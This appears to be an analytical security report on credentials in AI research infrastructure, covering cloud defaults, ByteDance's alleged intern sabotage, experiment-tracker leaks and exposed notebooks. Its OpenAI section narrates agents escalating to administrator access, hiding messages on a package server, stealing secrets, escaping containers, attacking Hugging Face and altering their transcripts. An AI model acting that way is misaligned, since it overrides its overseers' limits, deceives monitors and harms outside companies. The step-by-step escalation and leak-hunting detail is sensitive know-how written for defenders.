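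These companies' commercial interests probably affect which findings they publish and how alarming they make them sound. They have less reason to write about a platform that resisted their attempts. Their claims about permissions are easier to trust, since Google and AWS now acknowledge the broad defaults in their own documentation. The main disagreement is over whether a provider should narrow a risky default or just warn customers about it. A warning helps only the customers who read it, but when AWS narrowed SageMaker's default role, new customers benefited without having to know about the problem.

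A frontier developer's cluster may work quite differently from these rented services, where the provider creates the accounts. A developer that runs its own scheduler may have none of those accounts. It could have stricter rules, or an equally broad account that its own staff created. The mechanism still carries over, because it only requires code to obtain a job's credentials and use all of their permissions. None of these attacks depended on escaping from a container, so a stronger container would not have been enough to stop them while the code inside could still fetch and use those credentials.

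The tests also used files far smaller than a frontier model's weights. The model Hadad replaced was 601 bytes, and copying a few adapters is much quicker than copying terabytes. The experiments show that an account's permissions can allow such a copy, but they don't test whether a developer would notice the transfer or stop it in time.

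## Incidents at ByteDance and OpenAI

The cloud experiments took place in test projects and caused no losses. In two other cases, code with legitimate access to research computers did damage at companies. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its model training. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of its research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face.

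### An intern at ByteDance

The case became public in October 2024 through online reports that an intern had attacked ByteDance's training of large models. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The article's headline put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance disputed the scale of the losses described online.

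In November ByteDance sued the intern, a doctoral student, alleging that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 after becoming dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance says this disrupted a research project in its commercialization technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. It wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* reported that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case. No ruling seems to have been reported since, so the tampering remains an allegation.

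The damages claim is about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline. A company suing for its losses has little reason to understate them, so the claim somewhat supports ByteDance's view that the rumours were exaggerated. But ByteDance may have claimed only the losses it could document. Press accounts also differ on what the intern allegedly attacked. Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as ByteDance's training infrastructure for large language models, which sounds much broader than one team's research project.

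ByteDance hasn't published a technical report, so it is unclear which permissions the intern's code used. As in the cloud experiments, the intern might have edited a script, package or checkpoint that colleagues' jobs loaded, or used an account that all the team's jobs shared.

The alleged harm also differs from the theft of weights because it was, in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, unauthorized modification and denial of use. The main loss would have been computing time and researchers' work. Training runs often fail or perform badly for innocent reasons, so such tampering can be hard to recognize, which may help explain how it could have continued from June into July.

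### The shared credential at OpenAI

OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that is detailed enough for readers to follow individual credentials. Before the incident, the company ran training and evaluation workloads in separate containers for each run. Many containers had no internet access, but the AI agents in them often needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let the agents download packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server had access to the public internet so that it could fetch packages. Many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

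Sharing it probably looked harmless. The workloads needed similar packages, and public software isn't secret. OpenAI's timeline even calls it a "reader" credential.

On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file its task required, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw.

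METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) helps explain how agents could exchange messages through a server for installing software. The server, Artifactory, didn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see which packages other agents had fetched. On a later version of the board, agents left messages by creating folders in the server's cache, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. An administrator who granted those permissions unknowingly let supposedly isolated jobs communicate.

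By May 26, agents had also reached the internet by making the package server send requests for them using its own authority, which made the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the board or its significance.

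The agents gained administrator access on June 26, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. An agent found a flaw in how the package server renewed tokens and used it, with the shared credential, to obtain a token with administrator rights.

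Agents then created their own administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran commands under the package server's service account. They had started with a credential for downloading software and now controlled a server that many other research jobs relied on.

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until July 4, when their heavy traffic made the server unavailable. While investigating the outage, responders found the unauthorized administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

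### Internet access without the credential

OpenAI rebuilt the package server on July 6. It removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of the server that contained the token flaw and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

An agent reached a public website just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. The June route to administrator access was closed, but the server still accepted some requests without a login. Later that day, an agent used such requests to start a new message board that stored messages in folder names. Agents also found new ways to make the server contact outside addresses for them.

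Removing a credential reduces access only if the service refuses requests without one. If a server accepts anonymous requests, every job that can reach it over the network has the same access, and the log records no identity. On July 9, agents anonymously obtained access tokens from the rebuilt server that were valid for a year. Later attempts to use the tokens to gain administrator rights failed.

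In another event that day, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server, which had the connections that the virtual machine lacked. Blocking direct connections didn't isolate the agent's job, because the job could still use a service with wider network access.

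Agents could also use the package server to change what other jobs would run. On July 9, an agent exploited a different flaw to make the server store a container image the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted one. Any job that later requested the trusted image could have received the substitute and run it with the job's permissions. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

From July 10 to 13, agents attacked Hugging Face, which they thought might hold material related to their tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents began with user credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, including 14 with permission to write to Hugging Face. They used these and flaws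 in the platform to run code on 41 of its production machines.

The credentials the agents found partly determined what they could do next. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. Another agent had the token for a compromised worker's service account, which let it read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's tool for managing cluster access. With that secret, the agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, though this access was read-only at that stage. Within 13 hours of first running code in a single pod, agents had administrator or host-level access across several clusters.

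The agent with the machine's credentials had already run code on a production system, but narrow permissions stopped it from going further by that route. The worker's token gave more access because it could be used to read one secret that opened a much more powerful system. Administrators assessing an identity's access therefore have to include everything its readable secrets can open.

### From the package server to the cluster

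On July 13, agents found another flaw in OpenAI's package server, ran code on it and stole its signing key. The server used this key to sign tokens and later verify them. Anyone with the key could make a token the server would accept, including one for an administrator.

Six days later, agents based on a different internal model and working on a separate evaluation found the key in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read, along with other material left by the earlier activity. They used the key to make a new administrator token. Short token lifetimes don't protect against this, because whoever holds the signing key can keep making new tokens. The remedy is to replace the key, which requires knowing that someone has stolen it.

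By 14:43 UTC on July 19, agents had taken tokens for OpenAI's build system from files on a compromised machine. They had also used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets storage service, including master keys for the package server and credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also gained tokens associated with the company's cloud identity service.

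At 15:59, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container and take over the machine running it. They then gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes. Agents also created public load balancers, which route internet traffic to internal machines, potentially exposing a limited part of the research infrastructure.

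The timestamps suggest that the agents read the secrets more than an hour before the kernel escape. If so, a stronger boundary around that container alone would not have protected the secrets, because the agents already had access to usable cloud credentials. The order may be less clear, though, since OpenAI describes the access to these services as part of the wider escalation.

### The alert and the first containment

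OpenAI discovered the July 19 intrusion because of an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual identity-related calls to its cloud systems from roles associated with the research package server. Cloud systems use such calls to establish which identity a program has and what it may do. A package server normally does only a few tasks, so unfamiliar identity calls probably stood out more than they would have from a general research account that runs different code every day.

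The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the recorded time at which the secrets were read. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, the kernel escape had also happened and a new administrator account had been created. The monitoring worked, but the response was too slow to prevent the most serious steps.

Credentials also helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realize they were investigating the same attack. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. The companies also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in Hugging Face's evidence.

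In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It initially cut off all outbound network access from the research containers and required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine. It also blocked access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment altogether. (Lasting changes to its research security followed.)

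OpenAI then turned to the research model behind most of the attack. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Despite the company-wide response, it did not find and shut down the last running checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic, until July 29.

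OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys. A stolen old key can't open the newly encrypted files, but changing keys doesn't protect a readable copy that has already been taken out of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents reached any model weights. It reports no effect on customer data, product functionality or availability, but those categories don't cover research checkpoints. OpenAI had good reason for the lockdown even if no one had copied the weights, because it needed to stop its own staff from running a model that had just attacked another company. Whether the weights were safe depends on whether the 956 secrets, or the administrator rights on the cluster, gave access to checkpoint storage. A log of reads from that storage could show whether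 the agents reached the weights, but OpenAI has not published one.

### How much the companies' accounts can prove

Most public information about both cases comes from the companies themselves. ByteDance was preparing or pursuing a lawsuit when it described the intern's conduct. OpenAI had its reputation to protect, although its report includes embarrassing details, such as the decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings.

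METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, carried out a partly independent check. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But it concentrates on July 7 to 13 and doesn't cover the earlier incidents in training or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The researchers also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR supports the account of the July message board and the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for the shared credential in May, the path to administrator access in June and the 956 secrets.

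OpenAI's account also changed as the investigation progressed. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the evaluation environment "highly isolated" and said that models had broken out to get test solutions from Hugging Face. It described these findings as preliminary. The statement did not mention the message board, the internet access in May or the administrator rights on OpenAI's own cluster, so it left out most of the role that credentials played. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers.

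Some of the agents' own records were also unreliable. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had altered some of what was displayed, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. All the alterations it saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two findings may concern different records. Logs kept by a separate system, such as a storage service that records the identity behind each request, are more reliable for investigators, as long as the job can't edit them.

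These two cases don't show how often such incidents happen. ByteDance's became widely known through online reports, and OpenAI disclosed its own after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. A developer that contains a similar problem internally has much less reason to publish it. OpenAI made the June administrator access public only after the later attack on another company, and outsiders might never have heard of it if the agents had stopped when the server failed on July 4.

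### Which remedies fit which events

Each job could have its own credential, limited to the packages it needs and valid only while the job runs. This would have helped with some of the events in the OpenAI case, but it would have prevented fewer of them than the shared credential's role suggests.

| Event | Would a narrow credential for each job have prevented it? | Would it have made the event traceable to a job? | Other protection needed |
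|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged tampering at ByteDance | Possibly, if each job could change only its own files | Probably | Checks on changes to shared code |
| Messages on OpenAI's package server, May | Perhaps not, since permission to install packages later proved enough | Yes | A server that separates its users' activity |
| Internet access through the server, May 26 | No | Yes, if the server logged the identity behind each request | Limits on where the server can connect |
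| Administrator access, June 26 | Only if the credential could not be renewed | Yes, for the first step | A fix for the token flaw |
| New message board and internet access, July 8 | No, because the server accepted anonymous requests | Only if the server required a login | No anonymous access, and limits on the server's connections |
| Control of a sandbox's host machine, July 9 | No | Partly | A stronger sandbox |
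| Theft and reuse of the signing key, July 13 and 19 | No | Not reliably, since a forged token can carry a false name | Keeping the key away from the server's other code, and replacing it after theft |
| Reading of 956 secrets, July 19 | No, but narrower permissions for the service identities could have | Partly | Separate storage for the most powerful secrets |
| Kernel escape and control of the cluster, July 19 | No | Partly | A separate kernel for untrusted code |

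The administrator access on June 26 is the hardest to classify. The agent started with a shared credential, but the flaw was in how the server renewed tokens. A separate credential for each job might have worked just as well for the agent if the server had let it renew that credential in the same way. A credential that expired without renewal would have been safer. Separate credentials would still have made the response easier, because OpenAI could have revoked one job's access without disrupting every other workload that used the same login.

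Narrower permissions for supporting services, more than for research jobs, would probably have made the most difference on July 19. A package server doesn't need to read hundreds of unrelated secrets. If each service identity had been able to read only the secrets it used, the agents would have needed further flaws or credentials to get the rest. A developer that restricts the identity of every research job but leaves its package server with broad cloud access would still be exposed to this kind of attack.

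Limiting the internet access in May and July required better isolation. The package server could have held a copy of approved packages and had no internet connection, or a firewall could have limited it to a short list of package registries. Either measure would have reduced what agents gained by directing the server, whatever credentials they had. The first is somewhat inconvenient for researchers because somebody has to add each new package before a job can install it.

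Traceability would have been of limited help. On June 27, responders already knew which evaluation was behind the suspicious activity, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping it. A log with a separate identity for each job might have shown them how many agents were involved and which one had first gained administrator rights, and that could have changed the decision. But someone with the authority to stop a valuable experiment would still have had to recognize what the activity meant.

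## Credentials found in notebooks, experiment trackers and job logs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with credentials that other people had exposed on the internet. A research job can also expose its credentials inside the company, through the records it leaves behind. If a job prints an access token to a log, everyone who can read the log can use the token, with the job's permissions, until it expires. A company may let hundreds of people read its logs but only a handful read the weights that its jobs load.

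Many of these records end up in an experiment tracker, a service that stores each run's settings, measurements and output so that researchers can compare runs. Widely used trackers include Weights & Biases (W&B), MLflow and TensorBoard. Researchers record a lot so that they can repeat a result. *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises them to log values instead of leaving them implicit in the code. This is good scientific practice, but the tracker also stores any password that is logged along with those values.

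### What trackers record

A run's page in W&B shows the command that started the run, the machine's name, the configuration, the console output and the code (Weights & Biases, *View a specific run in a project*). If a researcher typed a key into the command, colleagues with access to the project can read it there. Set-up guides for popular MCP servers, which connect AI models to other tools, show users how to pass keys on the command line, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells scanners for leaked credentials. W&B hides the command from outsiders even in public projects (Weights & Biases, *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*), so a key in it should reach only colleagues.

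A library can also add a secret to a run's records without the researcher noticing. In an older support thread, *I think I stumbled upon an issue*, a LlamaIndex user reported finding an OpenAI key in W&B. LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, had included the key when it converted its model settings to text. A maintainer changed the code to leave the key out.

Jobs often receive keys as environment variables, as they can in Hawk. W&B's terminal viewer, which reads a run's local log file, lists environment variables beside the configuration. A script that saves its whole environment for reproducibility also saves every key in it.

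Weights & Biases (W&B) captures console output automatically, so a debugging line that prints a token can send it to the tracker. Error messages can also expose credentials, because they may include the address the program was trying to reach, and a database address can contain a username and password. Since August 2025, W&B has shown more of these errors on the run's log page during a "sweep", in which researchers try many settings, according to its *W&B SDK releases*. This makes failed runs easier to fix, but more people may see any credentials in the messages.

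Uncommitted code is easier to overlook. A researcher might paste a key into a script for a quick test and delete it before committing, which keeps it out of the repository. But if the tracker saved uncommitted changes when the run started, it still has the key. Weights & Biases can save these changes in a file called diff.patch, but its documentation is inconsistent about the default. According to one page, users need to turn on code saving to get this file, but elsewhere the documentation says that code is logged unless users turn this off. Neptune saves uncommitted changes by default, according to *Enable or disable Git tracking*, part of its older documentation. MLflow stores them only if the user enables an experimental versioning feature.

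TensorBoard displays event files that the program writes, so a credential usually ends up in them only if the code logs it, for instance by saving the full configuration as text. W&B can copy those files to its own server, where more people may be able to read them.

One job may also leave several records. On Databricks, a cloud platform for data and AI work, a training job submitted with the company's command-line tool creates both a job record, which includes the program's output, and an MLflow run. Anyone cleaning up after a leaked token has to check both.

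Researchers also leave credentials in files outside the tracker. A notebook file stores code and its output. If a researcher prints a token and then removes the print statement, the token stays in the file until they rerun the cell or clear its output. A crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, can contain tokens that the program never printed. Container images consist of layers. If one build step copies in a key file and the next deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the file, and every machine that downloads the image gets a copy of it.

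### How many leaked credentials still work

GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for passwords and other credentials, which it calls secrets. It recognizes many by the format a particular service uses and classifies others with machine learning. It also tested whether the secrets in some samples still worked.

| GitGuardian's sample | Date | Secrets found | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
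| New commits on public GitHub | 2025 | 28.65 million | Not reported |
| Secrets that had worked in 2022 | Retested January 2026 | Not reported | Over 64% |
| Self-hosted GitLab code servers left open to the internet | 2025 | 57,000 | 12% |
| Docker registries, which store container images, left open to the internet | 2025 | 23,000 | 15% |
| 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | Published March 2026 | 33,185 | At least 11% |

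The number of secrets in public commits rose 34% in a year, but the number of commits rose about 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit. Leaks of W&B keys rose 114%, which may be partly due to more people using the tracker.

The 64% figure is the most worrying. It means that most owners of a working credential still hadn't replaced it after about four years of public exposure. It doesn't mean that 64% of everything leaked in 2022 still works, because GitGuardian retested only secrets that it had confirmed as working that year. GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams copying a credential into build systems, container images and several repositories, then not replacing it because something might break.

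In November 2025, the security company Wiz scanned the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, leaving out a few with no GitHub presence, and found verified secrets from 65% of them (Wiz's *Exposure Report*). Unlike an ordinary scan, this one included old commits, deleted copies of repositories, logs from automated builds and the personal accounts of people who worked for the companies. A single leak by any of these people counted against the company, so the percentage doesn't measure how careless a typical researcher is. One company leaked a secret despite having no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organization.

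At one company that Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' W&B keys also exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz doesn't say how capable these models were, but the case shows that one leaked token can give access to far more than the experiment it came from. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, Wiz found keys in notebooks and in ordinary Python files. LangChain fixed its leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either failed to arrive or got no reply.

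### What public scans show about private logs

GitGuardian and Wiz didn't measure private experiment trackers, and an outsider can't scan one without permission. The nearest evidence is GitGuardian's 2025 finding that 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian suggests that developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to see their code. This seems plausible, but the internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers and may be larger or older than the public ones, which would also raise the percentage.

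Of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside organizations in 2025, 28% came entirely from chat, ticketing and documentation tools such as Slack and Jira. Only 4% involved a secret that appeared both in code and in another tool, so a company that scans only its repositories would miss most of the secrets people paste elsewhere. The same may well be true of secrets in job logs. GitGuardian rated 57% of the incidents found only in these tools as critical, against 44% of those found only in code. These ratings are weaker evidence than the small overlap, because GitGuardian uses its own scoring system and sells a product that searches these tools.

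The Shai-Hulud 2 sample gives some idea of how many credentials a working machine contains. This malware spread through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from the machines that installed it. About 59% of those machines were automated build machines, which, like training jobs, run other people's code unattended with credentials already loaded. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. These figures may not hold for a frontier developer, because GPU clusters mostly run Python and the developer may manage its credentials better than the average victim.

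These studies show that people routinely put working credentials in private records, but they don't measure how often this happens in logs at AI developers. A developer could measure its own rate by scanning its experiment tracker and testing each credential it finds.

### The tracker as a target

By default, an MLflow tracking server that keeps files in remote storage holds the storage credentials and transfers the files for its users, including any model weights (MLflow). According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, everyone with access to a server in this mode has access to the files that the server's role can serve. An intruder who reaches the server may therefore not need to search its logs for tokens. A company that runs one server for all its projects keeps the credentials for all their storage in one place.

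A job that sends its checkpoints through the MLflow server doesn't need a storage key that it could leak. MLflow also lets jobs access the storage directly, but then every job needs storage credentials.

MLflow can use logins to restrict who sees which experiments, but an administrator has to turn this feature on, according to its *Authentication with Username and Password*. The server accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and MLflow recommends adding authentication when someone opens it to the team.

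In August 2026, attackers used a flaw in the MLflow server to get credentials from cloud metadata services, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. The flaw let an outsider without a login make the server send requests to internal addresses and return the replies. The server was a confused deputy, much like OpenAI's package server. The public record of the flaw appeared on August 17, according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as exploited. The security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the flaw getting its official number, so an administrator who updated the server the next morning may have needed to replace its credentials too. It is unclear how many organizations lost credentials or what those credentials gave access to.

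Other MLflow flaws disclosed in 2026 had similar effects. One let an outsider read any file on the server, including files that might contain keys (GitLab, *CVE-2026-2614*, 2026). Another let an outsider run code under the server's service account (Zero Day Initiative, *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). Some installations shipped with a default administrator password (INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2026-2635*, 2026). Another flaw could send credentials from the server's environment to an attacker (Vulners, *CVE-2026-4035*).

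Missing permission checks also let an attacker overwrite other users' files, according to Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026). Since model files can carry code, the next job to load an altered file might run the attacker's code with the job's permissions. Version 3.10.0 fixed this, but a team still on that version was vulnerable to the August attack, which MLflow fixed in 3.15.0. MLflow is open source and very widely used, so many people look for flaws in it, and the long list they have found doesn't prove that it is less secure than other trackers.

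The tracker also adds a credential to the jobs that use it. OLMo-core, an open library for training language models, needs a W&B key in the job's environment to send measurements to W&B, according to *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.wandb*. If that key gives access to other runs, someone who steals it can search their logs for more keys. In February 2026, W&B added a way for programs that query its records to log in with an identity token instead of a saved key.

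### Illustration: a token in a log with 300 readers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job receives a token and immediately prints it to a log that 300 people can read. The token works for 90 days and gives access to 40 folders of checkpoints. Multiplying the number of readers by the hours the token works gives a rough measure of exposure in person-hours.

| Case | Readers | Time a token works | Person-hours | Folders it opens |
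|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 300 | 90 days | 648,000 | 40 |
| Shorter lifetime | 300 | 1 hour | 300 | 40 |
| Fewer readers | 10 | 90 days | 21,600 | 40 |
| Narrower scope | 300 | 90 days | 648,000 | 1 |
| Staff find and revoke the token after a day | 300 | 1 day | 7,200 | 40 |
| A week-long job prints a new one-hour token every hour | 300 | 7 days in total | 50,400 | 40 |

Cutting the token's lifetime to an hour reduces the person-hours by a factor of 2,160. The practical benefit is probably smaller, because colleagues tend to look at a log while the job is running. If 150 people open the log over 90 days, 15 of them in the first hour, the shorter lifetime reduces the number who see a working token by a factor of ten. The shorter lifetime may not help against a program that copies new log lines and tries any token it finds within seconds. An hour is also long enough to copy the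 two-terabyte model from the earlier example over a fast link.

Short-lived tokens lose most of their advantage if the job prints each replacement, because the log then always contains a working token until the job ends, even though each one expires within an hour.

Limiting the log to ten people removes most of the accidental readers, but it helps less if an intruder controls one of those ten accounts. Narrowing the token's scope to a single folder doesn't change who can use the token, but it limits the loss however quickly someone acts. If that folder holds the frontier weights, a thief can still take the most valuable files.

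### Keeping credentials out and making leaked ones useless

A job's configuration can contain the name of a stored secret instead of its value. The platform supplies the value when the job starts, so the tracker can save the configuration without saving the secret. Databricks' *Configure access to resources from model serving endpoints* tells users to put only values that "don't need to be hidden" in plain-text environment variables. Even when a secret is stored separately, the program receives its real value and can print it.

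Redaction catches some of those mistakes by replacing known secret values before the log reaches storage. It works best for keys that the platform supplied and can therefore search for. A token that the code fetched from the metadata service during the run may not be among the known values, and a simple text match will miss a key that the program has encoded or split across lines.

W&B users can turn off code tracking or keep diff.patch on their own machine. Either option prevents credentials in uncommitted code from being uploaded through this route, but a researcher may later be unable to work out exactly which code produced a result. An organization's administrators can enforce privacy settings for every team.

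Scanning finds some of the credentials that get through anyway. Many services start their keys with a distinctive prefix, which makes them easy to find. Other keys are random-looking strings that resemble the file hashes and run identifiers in training logs. A scanner strict enough to ignore the hashes and identifiers also misses these keys, and loosening it produces many false alarms. Wiz found that traditional scanners often miss keys for AI services, including W&B. Scanners can also miss keys when a service changes its format. W&B began supporting keys longer than 40 characters in October 2025, so a scanner that expects exactly 40 could miss the new ones.

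Testing whether a credential works helps staff decide which alerts to handle first, but each service needs its own check. GitGuardian has counted more than 1,270 providers that issue keys. About 1.3 million of the secrets in its customers' incidents are of kinds it can't test, and it rates 17,000 of those as critical. An AI developer's internal tokens are even harder for a commercial scanner to detect and test, because they have no published format and no public service to check them against. The developer can make them easier to detect by giving them a distinctive prefix and adding it to the scanner's rules.

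Once someone may have read a record containing a credential, staff have to revoke the credential, because deleting the record doesn't disable it. MLflow keeps a deleted run's data and files until an administrator purges them with a separate command, so that users can restore them. GitGuardian also found that some credentials from open Docker registries kept working after the owners had closed public access.

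When a credential expires, every copy of it stops working, including copies that no scanner has found. For direct downloads from Amazon's storage, the MLflow server creates a link that expires after 300 seconds by default. Anyone who has the link can fetch the file until then, but a copy found later in an old log no longer works.

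## Notebooks and remote shells that keep access open

Short credential lifetimes protect less when a researcher keeps an interactive session open for two weeks, because the platform may renew the session's credentials for as long as the session runs. In an interactive session, a researcher types commands on a cluster machine and sees each result immediately. An ordinary job, or batch job, stops when its program ends.

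A batch job's configuration names a program and often its input data, which helps an administrator work out what permissions the job needs. An interactive session has no declared task, so it needs permission for anything the researcher might try. A researcher may open a session on Monday to plot some results, load a checkpoint in it on Wednesday and leave it running over the weekend. The session's permissions stay available throughout, whether or not anyone is using them, which makes them standing privileges.

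Credentials also build up during a session. If the researcher logs in to an experiment tracker on Monday and pastes in a storage key on Wednesday, both credentials may still be in memory or in the home directory the following week, along with any that the notebook saved in its output. Anyone who gets into the session at that point can use all of them.

### Ways into a session

Many researchers work in Jupyter, writing and running code through a web browser. A Jupyter server normally runs under its user's account and includes a file browser and a terminal, according to *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018). The server has all of the user's permissions, but by default it accepts connections only from its own machine. However, many organizations now run notebook servers on corporate networks and shared platforms, according to *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*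 (2025).

In *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*, Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025) report that most users at the San Diego Supercomputer Center launched notebooks with the default settings. These sent traffic unencrypted, so someone watching the network could steal a notebook's address and password. The centre regards a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account".

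Remote editors create a similar opening. The researcher edits files on a laptop while a helper program on the cluster opens the files and runs commands under the researcher's account. Some of the editor's extensions may also run there with the same permissions.

A researcher can also open a shell, or command line, inside a job that is already running. In Kubernetes, the shell has access to the pod's service account token, environment variables and mounted storage. A person with few permissions can therefore use the broader permissions of the job.

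Cluster dashboards are easier to overlook because they look like monitoring tools. Ray's dashboard shows machines and jobs, but its programming interface also accepts new jobs. For years it had no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster.

### ShadowRay and other attacks on open servers

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported a campaign that the company named ShadowRay. Attackers found Ray dashboards on the open internet and submitted jobs to them, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The earliest signs dated from September 2023.

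Oligo Security found that the jobs could reach database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and Hugging Face tokens that could overwrite existing models. Many clusters ran as root, the account with full control of a machine. Many machines also kept a history of commands, which might contain secrets and from which an intruder could learn what the machine was for.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a later report from the same company, describes a second campaign that was under way by November 2025. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster. When an attempt failed, they used the error messages in the dashboard's job logs to correct it. One of their remote shells stayed open for 22 hours. On one server, a mounted folder held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers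 took database credentials from some machines. They could also have copied proprietary models, though Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report that they did.

Estimates of how many clusters were open vary widely. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected machines in the same month that Oligo Security reported thousands. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz gave two totals for exposed servers in the same report, over 200,000 and over 230,000. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. The compromised clusters are better evidence, and Oligo Security found hundreds of them in 2024. One compromised cluster in 2025 had more than a thousand machines.

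SecurityWeek's *Vulnerable Jupyter Servers Targeted for Sports Piracy* reported about 15,000 Jupyter servers reachable from the internet, of which roughly 1% let outsiders run code. By 2017, Jupyter required a login token by default, according to *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017). The low percentage is consistent with most people keeping that default, although the scan doesn't prove it. Attackers still target exposed notebooks, and Darktrace's *Qubitstrike* (2023) describes a campaign that took cloud credentials from them.

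A login also has to cover every route into the session. In April 2026, the developers of marimo, a smaller notebook program, disclosed that its terminal accepted connections without the login check that protected the rest of the program. An attacker used the flaw on a decoy server (a honeypot) 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026). In one visit, the attacker found and copied the decoy cloud keys in under three minutes. The case involved only one attacker and a decoy, so it shows how fast such a theft can be but not how common it is.

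A frontier developer presumably keeps its dashboards off the public internet, but its private network contains many other programs. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post for Ray's main developer, Anyscale, warns that every machine inside the network boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". Those machines could include a container in which an AI agent runs commands, as agents do at OpenAI.

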